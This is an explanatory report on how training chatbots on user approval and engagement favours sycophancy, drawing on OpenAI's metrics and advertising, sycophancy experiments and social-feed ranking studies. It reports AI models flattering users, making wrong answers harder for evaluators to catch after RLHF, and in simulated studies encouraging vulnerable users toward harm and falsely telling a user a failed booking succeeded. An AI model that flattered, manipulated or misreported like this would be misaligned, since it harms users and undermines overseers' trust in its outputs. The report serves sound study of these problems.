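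In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks how many people return each day, week or month, and treats their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

Return is a better measure of usefulness than minutes, because an assistant that wastes people's time may keep them longer in one session but give them a reason not to come back. However, people can also return out of habit, for company or for praise, and someone who received a wrong answer without noticing has no reason to leave. OpenAI's HH is a counterexample to treating return as a sign of usefulness. According to the four employees, it raised daily return, but the company later called its release "the wrong call".

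That same month OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users were distressed to lose the old model, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman quickly agreed to bring it back. Vocal users had objected to flattery in April, and now vocal users wanted a warmer model, so complaints alone were a poor guide to what most people preferred. By early 2026, when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o for good, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026).

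Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, telling staff that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. That target gave the people who design the product a reason to favour changes that bring users back, regardless of why they return. It isn't evidence that OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic, because a company can also reach such a goal by making its product more useful or entering new markets.

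In December, Altman went further with a "code red" memo that delayed other projects, including advertising, so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Schechner and colleagues report that the memo called for "better use of user signals", which include the one-click feedback used to train GPT-4o. Those signals had significantly raised engagement on internal dashboards that track daily users, and Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, Altman also wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two answers.

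OpenAI might be right that it can now use approval more safely. A developer with a good sycophancy test can train on users' choices and still reject a version that flatters them. This depends on how much flattery the test detects and how bad a result must be to stop a launch, and the memo as reported covers neither.

### Metrics and advertising in 2026

OpenAI continued to treat growth as a sign of success. It had aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* described adoption as "deepening" because people were using ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks. More varied use is some evidence that people find ChatGPT helpful, since someone who wants only praise has no need to use it for more kinds of tasks. But varied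 use doesn't show whether people rely on ChatGPT for tasks it does badly.

Even the count of users is inexact. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own study that it may count the same person more than once if they have several accounts, devices or browser cookies.

Advertising gave OpenAI another reason to care about usage. The company began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 for people on its free and cheapest plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and promises that ads will not influence answers. This rules out time spent as a harmful target, but not optimizing for people to return daily, which also creates more chances to show ads.

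SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, had resigned over its advertising strategy. According to *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*, she wrote that the company reportedly already optimised for daily users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". She had worked there for two years, but she cited press reports for this, so her claim adds little to the evidence in them.

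The early figures don't suggest that ads led people to spend longer with ChatGPT. Digiday cites estimates from the analytics company Apptopia that the average time daily users spent on it fell from 25.2 minutes a day in early March to 20.6 in mid-May, a drop of 18.3%. The data don't directly link the decline to advertising. People may have lost interest, or they may have got what they needed faster, which would be a success by the standard in OpenAI's August 2025 statement. Total time on ChatGPT would have stayed the same if the number of daily users had grown by 22%.

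By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as sales. An advertiser who pays by the click gains nothing from a long conversation in itself, so this arrangement probably rewards OpenAI more for frequent visits by people ready to buy than for long conversations.

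OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the ads have had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that people rarely dismiss them. This is mildly reassuring about how people feel, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it measures trust, and its updates on the ads give no figures for sycophancy. If it measures trust by asking users whether they trust ChatGPT's answers, a model that tells them what they want to hear could score very well.

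## Experiments on whether approval favours sycophantic answers

Researchers have tested whether people rate sycophantic answers higher, whether the same pattern appears in real use, and what happens to a model trained on approval. These studies are a more direct test of how strongly users' approval favours flattery, which the April 2025 episode can't show.

The strongest evidence comes from three randomised experiments with 2,405 people, which all found that people rate sycophantic answers more highly. Ratings of real conversations show the same pattern, but those answers were not randomly assigned. One study with human evaluators found that wrong answers became more convincing after training. The most alarming result, that a model learned to manipulate only the users who rewarded manipulation, comes entirely from experiments with simulated users.

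### What people's choices rewarded in 2023

To train an assistant on people's choices between two answers, developers often build a preference model, a second model that predicts those choices. Its scores serve as the reward signal. If people tend to prefer sycophantic answers, the preference model can learn to give those answers higher scores.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a leaning in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted this formula:

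probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)

Each f is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each w is the weight people seem to give the feature when choosing, and σ converts the total into a probability. On pairs the researchers had set aside, the formula predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large preference model trained on the same data.

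Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people chose, though not always the top one. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. An agreeable answer might therefore beat an otherwise equal one 56 times out of 100. People also favoured truthful answers, so being false counted against an agreeable answer.

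A second test used 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the possible answers either agreed persuasively or corrected the user. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the agreeable answer over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeable answer 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

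The 95% figure probably overstates the appeal of agreement. The agreeable answers were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no details, so the preference model may have rewarded a fuller answer. The crowd-workers also didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up. When they chose a falsehood, they did so because it persuaded them, so this part of the study is better evidence of overreliance than of a taste for flattery.

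### Three experiments on personal advice

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues objected in a 2025 review, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, that research on sycophancy did not evaluate how people perceive models' answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues had just run two experiments that did, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They added a third in the version published in *Science* in March 2026.

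Researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's actions or character rather than agreeing with a factual claim. They first measured how common it was in 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On general requests for advice and descriptions of wrongdoing, the models approved of what the user had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

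That last figure shows that the models judged these disputes poorly, but not that flattery was the reason. They had to choose between two verdicts, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the poster half of the time. The general requests are better evidence of flattery, because there the models approved more often than human advisers answering the same questions.

The experiments then tested how people react:

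- In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an answer that either approved of their behaviour or told them they were in the wrong. Half of the answers had a warm, informal tone and half a neutral one.
- In the second, 801 people did the same task, but the researchers told some that a person had written the answer and others that an AI had. An AI had written all of them.
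- In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Afterwards, participants rated the answers and themselves, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. The trust scales ran from 0 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic answer, in points:

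| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
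| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic answers higher and were more willing to return for more, but they also became more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had read a sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

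Sycophancy raised approval, but not by much. The spread of ratings in the live chat implies that a random person who had talked to the sycophantic model would give a higher quality rating than a random person from the other group about six times out of ten, counting ties as half. Many people evidently still thought well of a model that told them they were wrong.

An A/B test would still detect the difference easily. If 1,000 people rated each version, a gap of 0.46 points would be about seven times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. A company that chose the version with the higher average would pick the sycophantic one almost every time, even though a large minority of users might be just as happy with the other.

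### Liking flattery or disliking blame

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. If people rated a flattering answer 5.6, a neutral one 5.4 and a disapproving one 5.1, the experiment would find a gap of 0.5, but most of it would come from people's dislike of being blamed. A company choosing between a flattering model and a neutral one would see a gap of only 0.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that when they tried neutral answers, people often read them as approval.

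The live chat results are also hard to interpret because nobody had judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably. For them, the approving model gave the more accurate answer, and the lower ratings for the model that condemned them were justified. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because each came with a verdict from the forum. The effects there were also larger, though people had less at stake.

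The evidence on return use is also limited to intentions. After a single exchange, participants said how likely they were to use the model again, but nobody checked whether they did.

In the experiment on tone, a warm, informal style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and had little effect on their ratings. It mattered whether the answer approved of them. A developer therefore can't make flattery harmless by delivering it in a neutral tone. But an answer can be both warm and accurate, since the warm versions that told people they were wrong kept the same verdict and arguments as the neutral ones. The 2023 work on misconceptions suggests something similar, since a correction did much better when it came with an explanation.

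Participants were not good at recognising flattery. Cheng and colleagues report that they called the sycophantic model objective, fair or honest about as often as the non-sycophantic one. In the experiment that varied the source, participants who thought their adviser was more objective were also more strongly affected by its approval. Some users noticed and hated ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, but people have less to object to when praise sounds like an impartial verdict.

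### How users rated real conversations

Experiments that control which answer a person sees can't show how often sycophantic answers occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study.

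They looked for conversations that could disempower the user, by which they mean leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for this harm rather than the harm itself. They used three categories:

- Reality distortion covers answers that could give the user false beliefs. A mild case is failing to correct a mistaken statistic, and a severe one is confirming a delusion.
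- Value judgement distortion covers users who let the model decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion covers users who hand over personal decisions, for example by asking for the exact words to send to a partner.

One Claude model filtered out conversations with no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

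| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software.

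These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every case except the severe ones. The screening step also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe on at least one scale.

To learn how users felt, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall.

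This fits the experiments, but the comparison is weaker. People who ask Claude to confirm their suspicions about a partner may rate more generously than people whose code won't run. The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely. They still couldn't tell how the same person would have rated a franker answer, which Cheng and colleagues could estimate through random assignment. People also choose whether to rate a conversation, and Anthropic expects them to do so more often when it was unusually good or bad.

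Not everything in these categories is sycophancy. Flattering agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, but giving users a ready-made message they asked for isn't flattery. Some of those users may be glad of it years later. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

### When people acted on the advice

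In some conversations, users said or implied that they had acted on what Claude told them. Those who had sent a message Claude drafted often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". When there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below the baseline.

This fall is partly a result of the method. The researchers often identified such cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result therefore shows that approval ratings can reflect a bad outcome when the user recognises it and returns to the same conversation to say so, but not that most people who follow such advice come to dislike it. If 100 people send a message they shouldn't have, 40 regret it and five return to the conversation, the ratings can reflect at most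 five of those regrets.

By contrast, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed it. Users don't mark an answer down for a mistake they haven't noticed, as with a programmer who never notices a bug, but here the mistake can also make them more grateful.

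It is less clear whether people's preferences change with longer use. Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings straight after one exchange, and the Claude study examined each conversation separately, so neither could show whether people who enjoy praise at first tire of it later. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being. Those trials give a reason to doubt that short-term approval predicts lasting benefit, but people can keep liking something that doesn't benefit them.

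In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025. Anthropic says its models have become less sycophantic with each generation. Both could be true, because as models make fewer obvious errors, people have fewer failed tasks to rate thumbs-down, and personal conversations then make up more of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

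### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human evaluators to test whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a preference model or a similar stand-in for human judgement.

The researchers trained two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs. They rewarded the first using a preference model, and tried one trained on evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on general votes from the public site Chatbot Arena. They lacked enough human judgements of the programs, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a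 pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong output approved before training | Wrong output approved after training |
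|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed q, the share of answers that are right in the earlier formula, but it sharply raised e, the share of wrong answers that people accept. If half of the answers were wrong, the increase in e from 46.7% to 70.2% would by itself raise approval by almost 12 points, more than the entire 9.4-point rise. A developer who saw only the approval figures would have concluded that all three models had improved.

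The trained models' output had become harder to check. The question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and stopped contradicting itself when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators hadn't become lazier. Those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after training (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests.

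Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The models were tiny by today's standards, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. They would presumably have caught more errors with an hour for each program. Developers can also reward correctness directly when a task has reliable tests, as Cursor does in some of its training, but they can't do this for advice about a marriage.

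### A model that targeted two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Other language models played the part of users and gave the ratings. The researchers used no human participants, partly because exposing people to the resulting models could have been unethical.

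The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, in four situations where a user might reward bad behaviour. In one, a person tempted by drugs or violence wanted encouragement. In another, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage the first user and to tell the second that the booking had gone through.

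Because all of these simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the researchers also tested a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to treat everyone else properly.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an answer earns 1 if the user likes it and 0 if not, and a share g of users like only harmful encouragement. The model can then expect:

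- 1 − g if it gives everyone good advice
- g if it encourages everyone
- 1 if it can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it likes

When g is 2%, giving everyone good advice earns a reward of 0.98, while targeting earns 1.00. The gain is small, but the reward doesn't penalise targeting, so training can continue to favour it. Personalisation also earns its reward by giving different people different answers.

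Such behaviour is hard to find. When 2% of conversations involve a targeted user, a tester who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of them (0.98^50). The trained models also scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Pre-launch sycophancy tests, such as those OpenAI has promised to add, may therefore miss the problem if they don't resemble the affected conversations.

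Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour very little but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the reservation, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

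These results depend on how the researchers designed their simulated users. They wrote descriptions suggesting that some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that others were independent, which gave the model clues to learn from. Targeting also emerged when they removed the explicit mention of gullibility. They also decided what those users would reward. The study is good evidence that a model can learn through training to exploit such people if they exist and it can recognise them. It can't show how many real users would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement, or how easily a model could recognise them from their messages. The higher ratings in the Claude study make it more plausible that some would, but they are averages and don't identify a vulnerable minority.

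### Preference models that don't amplify the problem

Developers seldom train on thumbs ratings alone, and the other signals they use affect the result. In 2026, *Who's in Charge?* tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answer. If the preference model favoured disempowering answers, as the thumbs ratings did, selecting from more answers should have produced more disempowering ones.

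The preference model did little to steer Claude towards or away from sycophantic answers. This limits what we can conclude from Williams and colleagues, because it suggests that a reward combining approval with other standards need not push a model towards harm. But any sycophantic tendency Claude already had would remain. The result is tentative, since the model that graded the answers sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference.

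The 2023 study also found mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became less common: changing an answer to fit the user's stated belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same preference model, repeating the user's mistake became more common, as did giving kinder feedback on work the user said they liked.

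Some sycophancy was present before Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so approval can't be its only source. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, studied 13 versions of openly available models from five families. They found that dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions dropped confident answers as often as less confident ones.

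This means the habit arises after the base model is trained, but not necessarily from training on approval. A model could also learn to back down by imitating example answers in which a polite assistant apologises and corrects itself. Yao and colleagues identified a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin. A developer who removed user approval from the reward might therefore still have a model that backs down too easily.

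## Engagement ranking in social feeds and companion chatbots

Social media companies were optimising for users' reactions long before AI labs trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings. Facebook, Twitter and TikTok have more posts than anyone could read, so they rank posts by how they predict each person will react, a method known as engagement ranking. Some makers of companion chatbots, which people talk to for company rather than for work, have adapted the method to keep conversations going.

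### How a feed ranks posts

For each post it could show, the system predicts the chance that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each chance by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the post with the highest total first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and spending at least two minutes on it, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Facebook's system used more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

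Suppose a like is worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a comment 30. A user could see either a neighbour's garden photos or a post insulting a political party:

| | Weight | Garden photos | Political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 1 | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 5 | 4% (all "love") | 6% (all "angry") |
| Chance of a comment | 30 | 1% | 4% |
| Score | | 0.70 | 1.53 |
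| Users who say they want more posts like this | not counted | 70% | 30% |

The insult scores more than twice as high, although most users say they would rather see the photos. If the company stopped counting angry reactions, the insult would still score higher, 1.23 to 0.70, because angry comments count as much as friendly ones. The photos come first only if the company also cuts the weight of comments. At 5 points per comment, the photos score 0.45 and the insult scores 0.23.

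### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The weights in the example come from a change that Facebook made in 2018 to improve people's well-being. Adam Mosseri, then head of its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over posts from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, and they did, by roughly 5% according to Fortune (2018).

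Internal documents later showed that Facebook had another motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that the company feared people might eventually leave. To measure whether the change was working, Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.

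The change worked by these standards. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained that his most divisive posts were going viral while articles on self-care and animals struggled. These critics had reasons to blame Facebook, and BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic. But Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

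Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company removed the boost for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that the change reduced false content. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but wouldn't launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric whose side effects the change was meant to fix.

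Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook's data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news. When the company cut the ranking weight of an angry reaction from five to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before.

The Cato Institute objects that Facebook's original weights didn't single out anger. Every emoji reaction was worth five points, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love added far more points in total. That is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook deliberately rewarded rage. But a feed ranks individual posts against each other, so a post that draws mostly angry reactions still gets its boost from them, however rare they are elsewhere.

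Facebook disputed the Journal's account. Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the series relied on selective quotes from leaked documents, and that some proposed fixes have worse trade-offs than the problems they address. His reply doesn't discuss the 2018 ranking change. A spokesman told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. These points are reasonable, but they don't address the memos' narrower finding that the change rewarded angrier posts.

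### What Twitter's users said they wanted

Facebook's memos can't show how much of the anger came from the ranking, because people also choose whom to follow. Milli and colleagues separated the effect of ranking from the effect of those choices in a February 2023 audit of Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, which let the researchers compare each user's ratings of the two timelines.

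The table gives the difference between engagement ranking and chronological order in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological timeline ordinarily vary:

| Users' rating | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
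| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by engagement ranking, and those tweets made them a little happier as well as angrier. For political tweets, however, users preferred the chronological selection. Twitter's own experiments had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so a company that looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political tweets.

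The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that user had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement timeline, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. As in the results on sycophantic answers, asking people what they want can favour content that agrees with them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, they greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side.

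These results come from a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated twenty tweets for a survey, which differs from scrolling through a feed.

### When more use brings less benefit

A company could make this mistake even if it cared only about its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare it to that of a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

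In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and only the considered side's preferences count as the user's real benefit. Four quantities determine what happens during a visit:

- v is the average value of an item, such as a post or video, while the user still has a considered interest in the feed.
- W is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the same time.
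- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item makes the user go on to the next one by impulse.

A visit has two phases. While the considered side is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, each item brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the user gains nothing from the feed, but impulse keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs them W. Therefore:

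average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A platform can then lengthen visits in two very different ways:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More compulsive still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

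Visits grow from five items to eight in both the second and third rows, but the benefit rises in one and falls in the other. An A/B test that measured only visit length couldn't distinguish the two. If p rises to 0.9, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the user's considered side decides not to come at all. Engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero, as it would if a heavy user suddenly deleted their account.

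Compulsive content isn't always bad in this model. A funnier video may be both harder to stop watching and more worth watching, so the benefit can rise with p before it falls. The model doesn't use measured values of p or q from a real platform, so it shows that engagement and benefit can diverge but not how often they do.

Returning is better evidence of benefit than staying, because the considered side decides whether to visit. But the users in the second and third rows would both return, even though one gets four times as much from each visit as the other. The model also assumes that people can accurately judge what a visit is worth to them, which is less likely with an assistant such as ChatGPT, because they may not notice its mistakes.

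### Experiments that changed the feed

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested whether removing engagement ranking reduces affective polarisation, the hostility people feel towards the other political side. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), they gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but Milli and colleagues report that the experiment found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

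The chronological feed reduced the uncivil content people saw on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. In a companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the content that 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. They detected no effect on eight measures of attitudes, including polarisation and belief in false claims.

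These large experiments count against the view that a feed's ranking quickly changes what people believe. But each changed the feeds of a small group while everyone else's stayed the same. Publishers and parties still had the same reason to write angry posts, and those posts could still reach people with a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that such experiments can't measure how ranking affects what publishers and parties post.

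The participants had also used ranked feeds for years beforehand. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mattered by switching the ranking on for some users and off for others. In 2023 they randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks. The study included 4,965 users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

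In a study reported by Nature Asia (2026), people who switched from a chronological to a ranked feed used X more and became more conservative on current policy issues, while those who switched the other way hardly changed their views. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, the ranking had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A test that only turns a ranking off can therefore miss an effect the ranking has already had.

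The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, and a shift towards conservative policies isn't the same as greater hostility between parties. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested hostility more directly. They used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts within the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This changed how people felt about the opposing party. It may have had an effect when the 2020 experiments did not because it targeted hostile posts instead of replacing the whole ranking.

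### Training a companion to keep people talking

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research applied a similar method to its app, where people chat with characters such as friends, mentors and fictional heroes. The company trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. The chatbot then generated four possible replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score.

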